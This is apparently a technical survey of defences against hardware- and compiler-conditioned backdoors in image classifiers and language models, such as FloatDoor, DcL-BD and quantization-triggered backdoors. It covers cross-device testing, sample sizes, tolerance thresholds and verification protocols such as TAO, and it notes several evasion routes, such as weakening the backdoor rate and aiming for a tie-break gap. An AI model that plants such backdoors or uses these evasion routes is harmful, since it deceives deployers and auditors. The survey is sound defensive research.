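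A cross-device test of Llama-3.2 can raise a false alarm if it runs past midnight, because the model's standard prompt template includes the current date and the inputs therefore change. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make outputs appear to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

A cross-device check should make sure the input tokens and decoding settings match exactly before it compares outputs. This takes almost no extra work and removes most of the large false differences. The defender should leave the kernels as they are on each platform, though, because a backdoor may depend on them.

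### Deviations that identify the platform

The remaining deviations follow patterns consistent enough to reveal which platform produced them, although they look random because they go up on one input and down on another. Zhang and Foerster asked models for random words, split each logit in the response into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers. The classifier had to distinguish 18 combinations of GPU type, numerical format and attention kernel (the code that relates each token to the earlier ones). It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It identified all nine bfloat16 combinations perfectly and the nine float16 combinations 64% to 74% of the time, presumably because bfloat16's coarser rounding leaves clearer traces.

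In a setup closer to a commercial service, the classifier reached 99.1% on 16 combinations, half of which differed from the others only in how they divided the work among four GPUs. It could not distinguish between two GPUs of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, or between versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software on the same hardware. It also needed separate data for each common batch size.

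A model's text output alone can be enough to identify the hardware and software it runs on. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) built 30 systems from four engines, six attention kernels and three GPU types (H100, A100 and L4). They sent each system prompts that were likely to produce near-ties, such as yes/no questions and requests to recall a rare string of characters. With greedy decoding, a classifier identified the engine, attention kernel and GPU type correctly every time, using as few as 113 prompts. The classifier was trained on answers from the same 30 systems, so its perfect score means that each system's pattern of answers is distinctive and repeatable. When tested on a batch size that was not in its training data, it still identified the GPU type correctly in 68% to 97% of cases, depending on the language model.

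Random sampling partly hides the differences between GPU types. When the sampling temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the GPU type fell from 78% to 58%, compared with 33% for guessing.

One of their yes/no questions shows how large an honest deviation can be. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, a Qwen model gave "No" a probability of 62% on an A100, 50% on an H100, and 44% on an H100 with a different engine. The gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits changed by 0.75 between the first and last setups, about twelve times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured. Both the engine and the GPU changed, so the hardware may account for only part of this shift. A tolerance threshold based on typical deviations would flag this honest answer.

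Averaging over repeated runs does not remove a repeatable deviation, so a defender who wants to learn more needs to test more inputs. A noise level measured on one pair of platforms also may not apply to another pair, or to the same pair after a software update or a change of batch size.

FloatDoor makes a model's activations reveal the platform it runs on, but an honest model's outputs reveal the platform too. Identifying the GPU from a suspect model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, unless the hardware traces are clearly stronger than in an honest model with the same architecture.

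## Can testing on several devices before deployment expose the backdoor?

Testing on several devices can expose a backdoor that affects many ordinary inputs, such as FloatDoor's insecure-code backdoor, if the tests include the targeted platform and the kind of task the backdoor affects. It will almost always miss a backdoor that needs one particular picture or a secret trigger. Both conclusions are inferred from the attack papers' data, because no published study appears to have measured how well cross-device testing works against these attacks.

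The closest work is about quantization. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built two translation models that swap friend and foe in military messages, but only after the victim compresses the weights to 8 or 4 bits. The models swapped none of the friend-or-foe terms in the test before compression and between 56% and 85% of them afterwards. Dardini and colleagues recommend comparing a model's behaviour before and after compression, but leave designing and validating such a detector to future work.

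They also point out that testing the exact compressed model would have exposed the backdoor in every one of their experiments. A small test would be enough. Even at the 56% rate, four sentences with one such term each would show at least one swap 96% of the time. The tester would have to check those terms specifically, though, because BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell only from 33.4 to 31.3 for one compressed model that swapped 85% of them.

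### The procedure

A cross-device test keeps the weights and inputs fixed and changes only the platform:

1. Record a checksum of the weights, and prepare one set of inputs as final pixel values or tokens.
2. List the platforms, giving the device, driver, libraries, inference engine, numerical format and batch size for each.
3. Run every input on every platform with the same decoding settings.
4. Count the inputs for which two platforms give different labels.
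5. Repeat the test with an honest model of the same architecture, to learn how many disagreements are normal.

One run per platform is usually enough, because results on a single device are mostly repeatable. Cooper and colleagues note that different GPU architectures may use different kernels, so "NVIDIA data-centre GPU" is too vague for the list of test platforms.

The test only compares platforms with each other, so it doesn't need the correct answers. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, it can therefore use unlabelled inputs from a team's own service.

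### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose two platforms give different labels for a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that n random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who finds no disagreement in n inputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n.

Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on three classifiers without backdoors. They compared labels before and after compilation with three compilers on a CPU and a GPU, and found no disagreement on 100 random images in any of the 18 combinations. For each combination, this shows only that the disagreement rate is below about 3%. If a test on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's standard validation set, also found no disagreement, the limit would be 0.006%. A service that labels a million images a day could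 still have up to 60 disagreements daily.

The limit also has little bearing on an attack that uses one chosen picture, because it applies to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test images, whereas the attacker chooses the picture. Möller and colleagues took their target pictures from ImageNet's training set. A random sample of 50,000 of that set's roughly 1.28 million images would include a given target about 4% of the time, and a real attacker could use a photograph that nobody else has.

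Testing similar pictures, even a second photograph of the same scene, would probably not help either. When Möller and colleagues added noise to the target pictures, the backdoors faded quickly once the noise exceeded about 1,000 ULPs, which is far less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Even if the test set contained the target, the tester might not recognise it. In Chen and colleagues' larger tests, classifiers without a backdoor changed their labels on up to six images per 10,000, so 50,000 images could produce 30 harmless disagreements. The disagreement caused by the backdoor might not stand out, because the attack ties the scores of the top two labels, and the second is often a plausible label for the picture. A tester with a trusted copy of the original model can check whether the gap between those scores was originally large. Without such a copy, the tester has little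 evidence for telling the backdoor from a harmless disagreement.

An exhaustive test is possible only if the service accepts a small, fixed set of inputs, such as a menu of prewritten prompts.

### Clean inputs and secret triggers

Random testing has the same weakness against backdoors that need a trigger in the input. On clean images, Chen and colleagues' DcL-BD models agreed with their compiled versions about as often as clean models did. The backdoored model agreed less often than the clean one in 19 of the 36 combinations of classifier, compiler and device, equally often in nine and more often in eight. The largest shortfall was 0.06 percentage points, or six images in 10,000. Backdoored models may agree slightly less often overall, but the difference is far too small to help anyone judge a single model.

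Chen and colleagues also tested BELT, a conventional backdoor that works with or without compilation. Its lowest agreement rate was 99.91%, the same as DcL-BD's.

A tester could add triggers to the images, but guessing the right one is hopeless. The standard DcL-BD trigger is an 8-by-8-pixel square with three colour values per pixel. With 256 possible levels for each value, there are about 10⁴⁶² different squares.

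The language-model results of Wang and colleagues are even less encouraging for a tester who counts disagreements. On the medical and sentiment tasks, all seven of their backdoored models answered all 80 clean test inputs correctly, both in PyTorch's eager mode and with the Inductor compiler, so there were no disagreements in 1,120 comparisons.

The unmodified Qwen2.5-3B model answered 100% of the clean medical inputs correctly in eager mode but only 60% after compilation, so at least 32 of its 80 answers changed. A tester who rejected models whose answers often changed after compilation would have rejected this model and accepted the backdoored version. The figure comes from a single run, and such a large change is unusual. The unmodified model may have been close to a tie between "Yes" and "No" on many of the questions, and the attacker's training on the task may have widened the margins.

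Wang and colleagues used the word "TRIGGER" at the end of the prompt as the default trigger, and also tried "however". Ordinary test prompts could contain "however" by chance, which might expose the backdoor. A real attacker would presumably choose a string that never occurs in normal text.

### Which platforms should be on the list?

Even with the right inputs, a test misses the backdoor unless it includes a platform on which the backdoor is active. Möller and colleagues tried to make backdoors that work on only one of their five GPU set-ups. An attempt succeeded if the chosen set-up mislabelled the target picture and the other four labelled it correctly. The table shows the success rates, each based on 100 attempts.

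| Device that gives the wrong label | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100 in MIG mode | 93% | Not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 66% | 96% | 99% |

After a successful attack, a tester with the other four devices would see four correct labels, even when testing the chosen picture. Adding devices makes the attack harder, at least on the vision transformer, where the success rate was 94% to 98% when the attacker had to separate only two devices and 64% to 93% when one had to differ from all the rest. On the other two models, the success rate dropped only modestly. Nobody has published results for an attacker who has to keep the backdoor inactive on 20 or 30 devices.

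The two A100 entries are the same chip, but the vision transformer and EfficientNet compute slightly different values on a virtual card in MIG mode than on the whole card. The difference is large enough for a backdoor to give the wrong label in one mode and the correct label in the other. One likely reason is that a virtual card has fewer processing units, so the library selects different kernels. ResNet produced bit-identical outputs in both modes, so Möller and colleagues left the MIG set-up out of that model's test. A team that tests on a whole A100 and deploys on a virtual one has therefore changed platforms.

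Testers need to take similar care with Apple computers. Loose and colleagues ran a language model on the M1, M2, M2 Pro and M4 chips. They found no measurable difference between the chips when the model ran on the CPU, but all four differed when it ran on the built-in GPU, which people normally use for language models. Testing the model on an M1's CPU would therefore not show how it behaves on an M4's GPU.

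Only a few platforms can substitute for each other. Among the 23 platforms that Loose and colleagues compared, the only matching pairs were two Intel Xeon processors and two AMD EPYC processors. None of the four has built-in support for bfloat16, so their software falls back on float32 arithmetic, which presumably explains the match.

The choice of compiler can matter as much as the choice of chip. Chen and colleagues aimed one DcL-BD backdoor at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where the trigger worked 99.79% of the time. Under the other five combinations of compiler and device, the trigger produced the attacker's label about 10.8% of the time, roughly chance for a classifier with ten classes. One of those five was PyTorch's compiler on a CPU, so a tester who had only that version would have missed the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

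Dardini and colleagues found something similar with compression formats. One translation model, with a backdoor made for 8-bit compression, swapped 84% of the friend-or-foe terms in that format. It swapped 46% in the 4-bit format NF4, but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. Testing a model in one 4-bit format is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another. Dardini and colleagues consider testing in several formats a partial defence, mainly useful against an attacker who doesn't know which format the victim will use.

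These results are less of a problem for a company that deploys a model than for an auditor who certifies it for everyone. The company can test the model on the exact set-up it will use, but has to repeat the test when it changes the GPU type, driver or inference engine, since any of these can change the kernels. The auditor would have to test every platform that any user might choose, and an attacker needs only one that the auditor missed.

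### How many answers would expose FloatDoor?

FloatDoor's invisible character is the easiest backdoor output to detect. For the hardest pair of platforms, the H200 and the H100, the first token was the right character for the platform 92% of the time on average. Both platforms must therefore have produced their assigned characters, which differ, on at least 84% of prompts. In a model without the backdoor, a given token differs between two GPUs only about 0.3% of the time. Comparing first tokens on ten prompts would show eight or nine disagreements if the backdoor were present and almost certainly none if it were absent.

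The insecure-code version takes more work, because the tester has to compare how often the model writes vulnerable code on each platform. In Loose and colleagues' test, the rates were 49.0% on the targeted A100 and 15.7% on the H200. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each platform. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the two FloatDoor rates, the result is

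n = 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.132) / 0.111 ≈ 27.

So 27 answers from each machine would usually be enough if the answers were independent. The next table applies the same formula to less favourable cases.

| Case | Answers needed per platform |
|---|---|
| 49.0% against 15.7%, two platforms | 27 |
| The same, with a standard correction for small samples | 33 |
| The same rates, but five platforms and so ten pairs, with an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5% | 46 |
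| A weaker backdoor, with 25% against 15.7%, two platforms | 290 |

The last row shows that an attacker could make the backdoor harder to detect by having it add vulnerabilities less often. It would do less damage per answer, but the tester would need about ten times as many answers to find it.

It is also optimistic to assume that the answers are independent. Some coding tasks lead to mistakes more often than others, so answers to the same task tend to be safe or unsafe together. If the tester collects three answers per task and the correlation between them is 0.5, the required number doubles to 54. With greedy decoding, repeating a task on the same platform should produce the same answer. The tester should therefore use many different tasks rather than many attempts at a few.

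The calculation assumes that the tester's list of platforms includes the A100, or some other platform on which the model misbehaves. Loose and colleagues report results for only the A100 and the H200, so it is unclear what the model would do on a third device. General benchmarks would give no sign of the problem, so the tester must also suspect that it concerns code, and have suitable tasks and a tool such as CodeQL that detects security mistakes.

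A tester who suspected political bias would need different prompts and a different measuring tool. Dardini and colleagues used an automatic classifier of political stance to compare summaries from two small language models before and after compression. They measured a rightward shift of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that the classifier is only a proxy for bias, and they ran each setting once. Still, comparing the two versions of each model revealed a change that testing the uncompressed version alone could not have shown.

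Testers do not always need to compare platforms. If they have the original model and know that 11.8% of its answers contain vulnerabilities, which was the rate before the final stage of the attack, about 20 answers from each model on the A100 would be enough. Comparing platforms is most useful when there is no trusted original.

### Could a tester search for near-ties?

A tester can also construct inputs on which two platforms are likely to disagree. Chen and colleagues' search for near-ties shows how this might work, although they did not use it as a defence. They started from 100 ImageNet photographs and adjusted the pixels step by step. When the compiled model gave an adjusted picture a different label, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. The search succeeded in 31 of 100 popular, unmodified image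 models.

Devices can disagree about an input even without a backdoor, because every classifier has near-ties. If someone gradually turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label has to change somewhere along the way, and at that point the two highest logits are equal, so any numerical deviation can decide the answer. A search that follows the model's gradients will usually find such a point in a clean model too.

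Chen and colleagues' 80% rule is stricter than requiring a single disagreement, but it still flagged 31% of these models. If one in 1,000 downloaded models contained a backdoor and the search caught all of them, it would flag about 311 of every 1,000 models, and 310 of those would have no backdoor.

The search may also miss some backdoors. It leads to the near-tie closest to the starting photograph, which may not be the attacker's picture. A DcL-BD trigger probably doesn't produce a near-tie in the final logits, because it switches on a strong signal inside the compiled model.

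Margins are more useful for saving time. Since ordinary rounding can change the answer only on near-ties, a tester could run a large set of images on one device and rerun only the near-ties on the others. This would work for attacks like the one by Möller and colleagues, provided the set contains the chosen image. It would probably miss FloatDoor, whose changed answers need not be near-ties.

### Running backdoor scanners on each platform

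Backdoor scanners look for signs of tampering without knowing the trigger in advance. Chen and colleagues ran four of them on their DcL-BD models before compilation:

- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label, and treats an unusually small one as suspicious.
- SCAn looks for statistical anomalies in how the model handles each class.
- MM-BD looks for a label that the model can favour by an unusually large margin.
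- STRIP disturbs the input and checks whether the model's answers respond in the normal way.

All four scanners gave the DcL-BD models scores similar to those of clean models, while the conventional BELT backdoor generally stood out. The scanners had little to detect because the DcL-BD trigger has almost no effect on the uncompiled model.

The obvious next step is to scan the model on the serving platform, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a test. One obstacle is that trigger reconstruction needs gradients, and many compilers produce programs that can no longer calculate them. Programs produced by PyTorch's compiler still can, and Wang and colleagues relied on this when they trained their backdoor. Switching GPUs should not cause this problem either, since the same PyTorch code can calculate gradients on each one. Scanning on the serving platform therefore looks practical in these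 cases, but its detection rate is unknown. It would also be of little use against Möller and colleagues' attack or FloatDoor, since neither has an input trigger to reconstruct.

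## How is a tolerance threshold set, and what does it let through?

Honest models rarely produce identical bits on two types of GPU, so a cross-device check on numerical values has to accept small differences. The most common rule compares each value a from one platform with the matching value b from the other, and accepts the pair if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|.

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed allowance, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which makes the allowance grow with the size of b. For large values, most of the allowance comes from rtol, which is appropriate because rounding errors also grow with the size of a number. Near zero, the relative part shrinks to almost nothing, and atol keeps the check from rejecting harmless differences.

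PyTorch's *torch.allclose* function uses an rtol of 0.00001 and an atol of 0.00000001 unless the user changes them. With these settings it accepts 10,000 against 10,000.1 but rejects 0.0000001 against 0.00000001. The function assert_close, in PyTorch's *torch.testing* module, has separate defaults for each numerical format:

| Format | rtol | atol | Largest difference accepted at a value of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
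| float64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000021 |
| float32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.000036 |
| float16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.32 |

The software developer drisspg (2025) tried to find out where these numbers come from by comparing each default rtol with the largest relative error that rounding a number once can cause. The default was 2 times this error for float16, 4 times for bfloat16, 22 times for float32 and about 900 million times for float64. drisspg found no explanation for the exact values. Programmers mostly use the function to test whether code works, and PyTorch encourages them to choose tolerances that fit their case. The defaults have no particular meaning for security.

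### The check passes and the label changes

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 4.00002 and "dog" 4.00001 on the audit platform, and the two values swap places on the serving platform. Each logit has moved by 0.00001. For values near 4, torch.allclose accepts a difference of about 0.00004, and assert_close accepts about 0.000015 in float32. Both checks pass, although the label has changed from cat to dog.

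A tighter tolerance would catch this case, but the attacker can bring the logits closer together so that a smaller shift swaps them. Float32 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.0000005 apart, a spacing called one ULP. The swap above is a shift of 21 ULPs, but a shift of one can be enough. Only a tolerance of zero rules that out, and it flags nearly every model without a backdoor.

The same thing happens in bfloat16 without an attacker. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a language model switched between "know" and "have", and one logit appears to have moved by 0.125. If the logits were around 20, assert_close would have accepted a difference more than twice as large.

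The defender can compare the labels as well as the logits. That check flags the swap, but it also flags benign near-ties. To tell the two apart, the defender has to know how large a label change ordinary rounding can cause.

### The margin rule

Let τ be the largest amount by which any logit differs between two platforms. The gap between two logits can then change by at most 2τ, so a label that leads by a margin of m on one platform can lose its lead on the other only if

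m ≤ 2τ.

If the margin in a single run on one platform is larger than 2τ, the model gives the same label on every platform for which τ holds. This rule guarantees only agreement between platforms, so a label that is wrong on all of them also passes. For a language model, the rule applies to one token at a time, with the same preceding text and greedy decoding.

Inputs with a margin of 2τ or less get no certificate, and the defender has to decide what to do with them. A larger τ puts more inputs in this group. For the honest yes/no question about the 1966 World Cup, the gap between the two answers changed by 0.75 between set-ups, so τ would have to be at least 0.375 to cover it. If Cooper and colleagues' figures for small margins hold up to 0.75, between 4% and 13% of a language model's tokens would then get no certificate.

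If the audit platform ranks label A first by a margin of m₁ and the serving platform ranks label B first by a margin of m₂, the gap between A and B has changed by at least m₁ + m₂. If no logit moved by more than τ, that sum is at most 2τ. Ordinary rounding therefore doesn't explain a disagreement in which both margins are large. In the "know" and "have" case, the two margins add up to about 0.125. The sum would probably be much larger for FloatDoor's invisible characters, and it would be almost zero for a planted near-tie.

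### Why an honest τ may not hold for a malicious model

Everything above depends on τ, which in turn depends on the weights. A defender who measures τ on ordinary models learns how much two platforms' outputs differ for weights that haven't been tampered with, but an attacker can choose other weights, for which that measurement may not hold.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) studied verifiers, which are programs meant to prove that no small change to an input can change its label. The verifiers they examined prove this for an ideal model that computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that respond to the order or precision of the deployed arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed network's behaviour. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the deployed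 network doesn't use it.

The order of addition can act as such a switch. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. If a model's weights produce a sum like this, the result differs by 1 depending on the order of addition, and later layers can multiply that difference by any factor.

If the switch reacts on every input, a defender who runs the model on both platforms will see a very large deviation. Relying on one platform is dangerous. Even if the audit platform shows a margin of 10 and the defender measured a τ of 0.1 on honest models, the certificate is worthless, because this model's logits change by far more than 0.1 on the serving platform. Measuring τ on the suspect model itself is better, but ordinary inputs may not produce the largest deviation. With DcL-BD or the Universal Optimization Backdoor,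 the deviation becomes large only when the input contains the attacker's trigger.

### Thresholds from arithmetic and thresholds from measurement

A defender can instead calculate how much rounding error a given computation could produce. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines such calculated bounds with thresholds measured on real GPUs. TAO is a protocol for customers who rent computing power and want evidence that the provider ran the agreed model. It sets a threshold for each operator, a single step such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators each.

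The calculated bounds start from one arithmetic operation. The computed result equals the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u, and u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. In a sum of n terms, each term passes through at most n − 1 additions and collects one such factor at each. If s is the exact sum of x₁ to xₙ and ŝ the computed one, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · Σ|xᵢ|, with γₖ = ku / (1 − ku).

This worst-case bound holds for every order of addition, so two platforms that add the same terms in different orders can differ by at most twice as much. It is very pessimistic, because it allows for every rounding error pushing in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, they partly cancel, and a smaller factor can replace γₖ:

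γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√k·u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√k·u.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). Yao and colleagues set λ to 4, which gives about 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the worst-case factor is about 0.00024 and the probabilistic factor is about 0.000015, which is sixteen times smaller.

For operators with several steps, TAO carries forward the error from the previous steps and adds the new rounding error at each step. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by subtracting the largest score, taking exponentials, summing them and dividing. TAO stops accumulating error at the end of the operator because error bounds that run through an entire deep network become too wide to use.

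The worst-case bound remains valid for malicious weights, but the weights that make the sum sensitive to order also widen the bound. For the sum with 2²⁴ above, the bound is about 4, so the harmful difference of 1 passes. The probabilistic version has a further weakness because it assumes that rounding errors are independent, and an attacker who picks the weights may be able to make them dependent. Yao and colleagues did not need to consider this, since their attacker cannot change the weights.

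The measured thresholds come from running the model on four GPUs (an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100) and comparing each operator's output between every pair:

1. For each input and each pair of GPUs, compute the absolute and relative difference of every element in the operator's output.
2. Record the percentiles of these differences, from the 1st through the median to the maximum.
3. For each percentile, keep the largest value found over all inputs and all pairs.
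4. Multiply by a safety factor of 3.

An operator passes if its whole profile stays below the thresholds. Percentiles make it harder to hide a change by spreading it across many elements, since a small shift in every element raises the median even if the maximum looks normal. They also let the check compare outputs of different sizes, which occur when prompts differ in length.

Yao and colleagues calibrated on 50 inputs per model and found that the percentiles had mostly stabilised by then. Some safety factor is still sensible, because for any single quantity about one new honest input in 51 would exceed the largest of the 50 measurements.

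On language models, the measured thresholds were far tighter than the calculated bounds. For most of Qwen3-8B's operators, the differences between GPUs ranged from a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, while the bounds ranged from a thousandth to a hundredth. On the image classifier ResNet-152, both were around a hundred-thousandth, although the bounds had a longer tail of larger values.

### How TAO settles a dispute

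Before any run, the model's owner publishes the measured thresholds, along with cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the operator list. The provider runs the model and posts fingerprints of the input and output. Anyone can then repeat the run as a challenger and open a dispute if the results differ by more than the thresholds allow.

In a dispute, the provider splits the computation into consecutive slices. The challenger reruns them and picks the first slice whose output falls outside a tolerance threshold, which means accepting everything before it. They repeat this process on the chosen slice until a single operator remains, with an input that both sides accept. With two slices per round, this takes 11 to 13 rounds on the tested models, and the challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation of a normal run.

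The final check covers only one operator. The provider loses if its output falls outside the calculated bound. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the tighter measured thresholds.

### How often TAO is wrong

To test the thresholds, Yao and colleagues acted as a dishonest provider who adds small errors to the intermediate values. They used an optimiser to search for errors that would change the model's answer to a chosen target without exceeding any threshold. The tests covered 1,250 targets for the measured thresholds and 2,500 for the calculated bounds, divided into five groups by how far the target was behind the top answer. The table gives the range of success rates across the five groups.

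| Model | Measured thresholds, with a factor of 1, 2 or 3 | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The measured thresholds raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, even without the safety factor. That puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.3% for the GPUs and software used in the calibration. A new GPU or library version can produce differences that exceed the old thresholds, and Yao and colleagues accept that someone then has to recalibrate.

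They give no false-alarm rates for the calculated bounds. An honest run cannot break the worst-case bound if the hardware follows the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. The probabilistic bound could in theory fail for up to 0.07% of sums, which would be many in a large model. This seems unlikely to matter, because the differences they measured were usually far below the bounds.

The absence of successful attacks under the measured thresholds is less reassuring when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The attacker's targets were chosen at random from their group, and even the nearest fifth of Qwen3-8B's vocabulary contains about 30,000 tokens, so the target was almost never the runner-up. It was typically 18 or more logits behind the top token. Failed attacks on this model still narrowed the gap by about 0.8 logits on average without the safety factor and by about 2 with it, so a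 runner-up only half a logit behind could probably have overtaken the top token without exceeding any threshold. On BERT-large, the attacks narrowed the gap by at most 0.06 logits.

For close decisions, Yao and colleagues propose a tie-break rule fixed in advance. When the scores of two labels are within the tolerance of each other, every platform picks the same label, such as the first alphabetically. This would make two GPUs give the same label on a near-tie planted by the method of Möller and colleagues. But the rule works only if both GPUs also treat the same cases as ties. If it covers gaps up to t, an attacker who knows t could aim for a gap of almost exactly t, so that rounding puts the gap within t on one GPU and above t on the other. Nobody appears to have tried this, but the attack would need only a different target gap.

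### An honest run of malicious weights

TAO is designed to catch a dishonest provider who departs from the agreed weights or computation. A hardware-conditioned backdoor is in the agreed weights themselves, so an honest provider who runs them faithfully passes every operator check, because each operator computes correctly and rounds normally.

If a provider runs FloatDoor on an A100 and a challenger reruns the model on an H200, the enlarged internal difference could be big enough to start a dispute. The two sides would then narrow the dispute down to one operator and give that operator the same input. The outputs would differ only by ordinary rounding, so the provider would rightly win. FloatDoor's large difference builds up over several layers, each enlarging the difference it receives from the one before, but the final check starts from a shared input and so contains no inherited difference.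 This follows from the design of the two systems, and nobody has reported running one against the other.

In TAO, the model's owner publishes the thresholds, but with a backdoored model the owner may be the attacker. Others can repeat the calibration, but if they use the same weights, they will measure the same enlarged differences and confirm the thresholds.

A passed TAO check helps the defender narrow down why two platforms give different answers. If both runs are faithful, the provider did not tamper with the computation, so the difference comes from the weights or from ordinary rounding.

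### Which quantity to compare

Two related methods for checking providers also replay the agreed weights, so they have the same limitation. But their tests show how much evidence different quantities provide.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. Large values are much more stable across GPUs than small ones, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. In 2,000 test queries, the floating-point exponent matched exactly for 99% of the 64 largest values, compared with 91% of all values. With the bfloat16 format, the check accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents among the 128 values, plus small differences in the remaining digits. In the paper's tests, honest runs stayed within these limits across different GPUs, attention kernels and ways of dividing a model among several GPUs, and the method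 detected every change of model, prompt or precision.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds, which is wide enough for every model, fails to detect subtler changes such as quantization. *DiFR* calibrates separately for each model and compares two detection methods. The first uses only the output tokens. It runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, with the random seed fixed so that sampled tokens are also comparable, and measures how much higher the copy scores its own choice of token than the provider's. The difference is zero for the more than 98% of tokens that match. The second method compares compressed activations. The token method needed 300 tokens to detect a model with weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly, while the activation method needed two.

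Activations are therefore much more sensitive, at least to a change that affects the whole model. The token method has a different advantage for cross-device checks, because it measures how strongly the platforms disagree. A benign disagreement usually gets a small score because the two tokens were nearly tied. FloatDoor's invisible character would probably get a large one, but the check would have to score that token alone. Karvonen and colleagues normally cap each token's score and average over many tokens, and a single strange character at the start would barely change an average over 300 tokens.

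They also show that making one threshold cover several platforms can weaken detection. For one Qwen model, pooling honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs widened the accepted range so much that a slightly wrong sampling temperature became hard to detect. Detection was much better when both sides used the same H200 set-up. A defender who wants to compare an A100 with an H200 cannot avoid the difference between them, but can at least calibrate the threshold on that pair alone instead of on all the GPUs available.

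The next table applies these quantities to the known attacks. It assumes that the defender tests an affected input on the right two platforms and uses thresholds from a clean model. All entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because no paper has tested these combinations.

| What the check compares | Planted near-tie | FloatDoor | Input trigger plus compiler | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
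| Logits, within a tolerance | Accepts | Probably flags | Flags | Usually accepts |
| Labels or tokens | Flags | Flags the invisible character; also flags the insecure code, among many harmless differences | Flags | Flags some near-ties |
| Labels or tokens, flagged only if the two margins add up to more than 2τ | Accepts | Probably flags | Probably flags | Rarely flags |
| Activations, within a tolerance | Probably accepts | May flag | Probably flags | Usually accepts |

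Only a plain comparison of labels flags a planted near-tie, and that comparison cannot distinguish it from one that occurs naturally. The attack by Möller and colleagues often works without changing the deviations between devices, so a tolerance that accepts those deviations in a clean model must also accept them in a backdoored one.

### Would FloatDoor's internal difference stand out?

FloatDoor depends on a difference in activations that is larger and more consistent than usual. A threshold on activations therefore seems a natural defence, but whether it works depends on where the threshold comes from. This is an inference from measurements by Loose and colleagues, who did not test such a check.

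A defender who calibrates on the suspect model counts the backdoor's signal as normal noise and sets the threshold too high to detect it. Six layers after the altered layers begin, the average difference between an H200 and an A100 was 0.075. If the defender measures this and applies TAO's safety factor of 3, the threshold is 0.225. Every later run differs by about 0.075 and passes, including the runs in which the model writes insecure code.

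A clean model of the same architecture gives a better reference, and Loose and colleagues published enough to estimate how much better. FloatDoor leaves the first layers unchanged, so up to that point the difference between platforms is the same as in the original model. The difference then grows by some factor over the next six layers. If the threshold is three times the clean model's difference, the check detects the backdoor only if that factor is more than three times the clean model's factor over the same layers.

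| Platforms | Growth in the altered model | The backdoor stands out if the clean model grows less than |
|---|---|---|
| H200, H100 | 5.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| H200, Yitian-710 | 6.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| H200, A100 | 9.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| H200, TPU, Graviton | 26-fold | 8.6-fold |
| H200, A100, DGX Spark | 80-fold | 27-fold |

Loose and colleagues show the clean model's growth only as colour maps, so the comparison can't go further. The group with three NVIDIA devices would very likely stand out. The H200 and H100 might not, especially because TAO uses the largest difference over all calibration inputs rather than the average.

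The defender can improve the odds of detection by checking the tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer, where the enlarged difference is concentrated. The prompt's own tokens show little of it, so averaging over a long prompt would dilute the signal.

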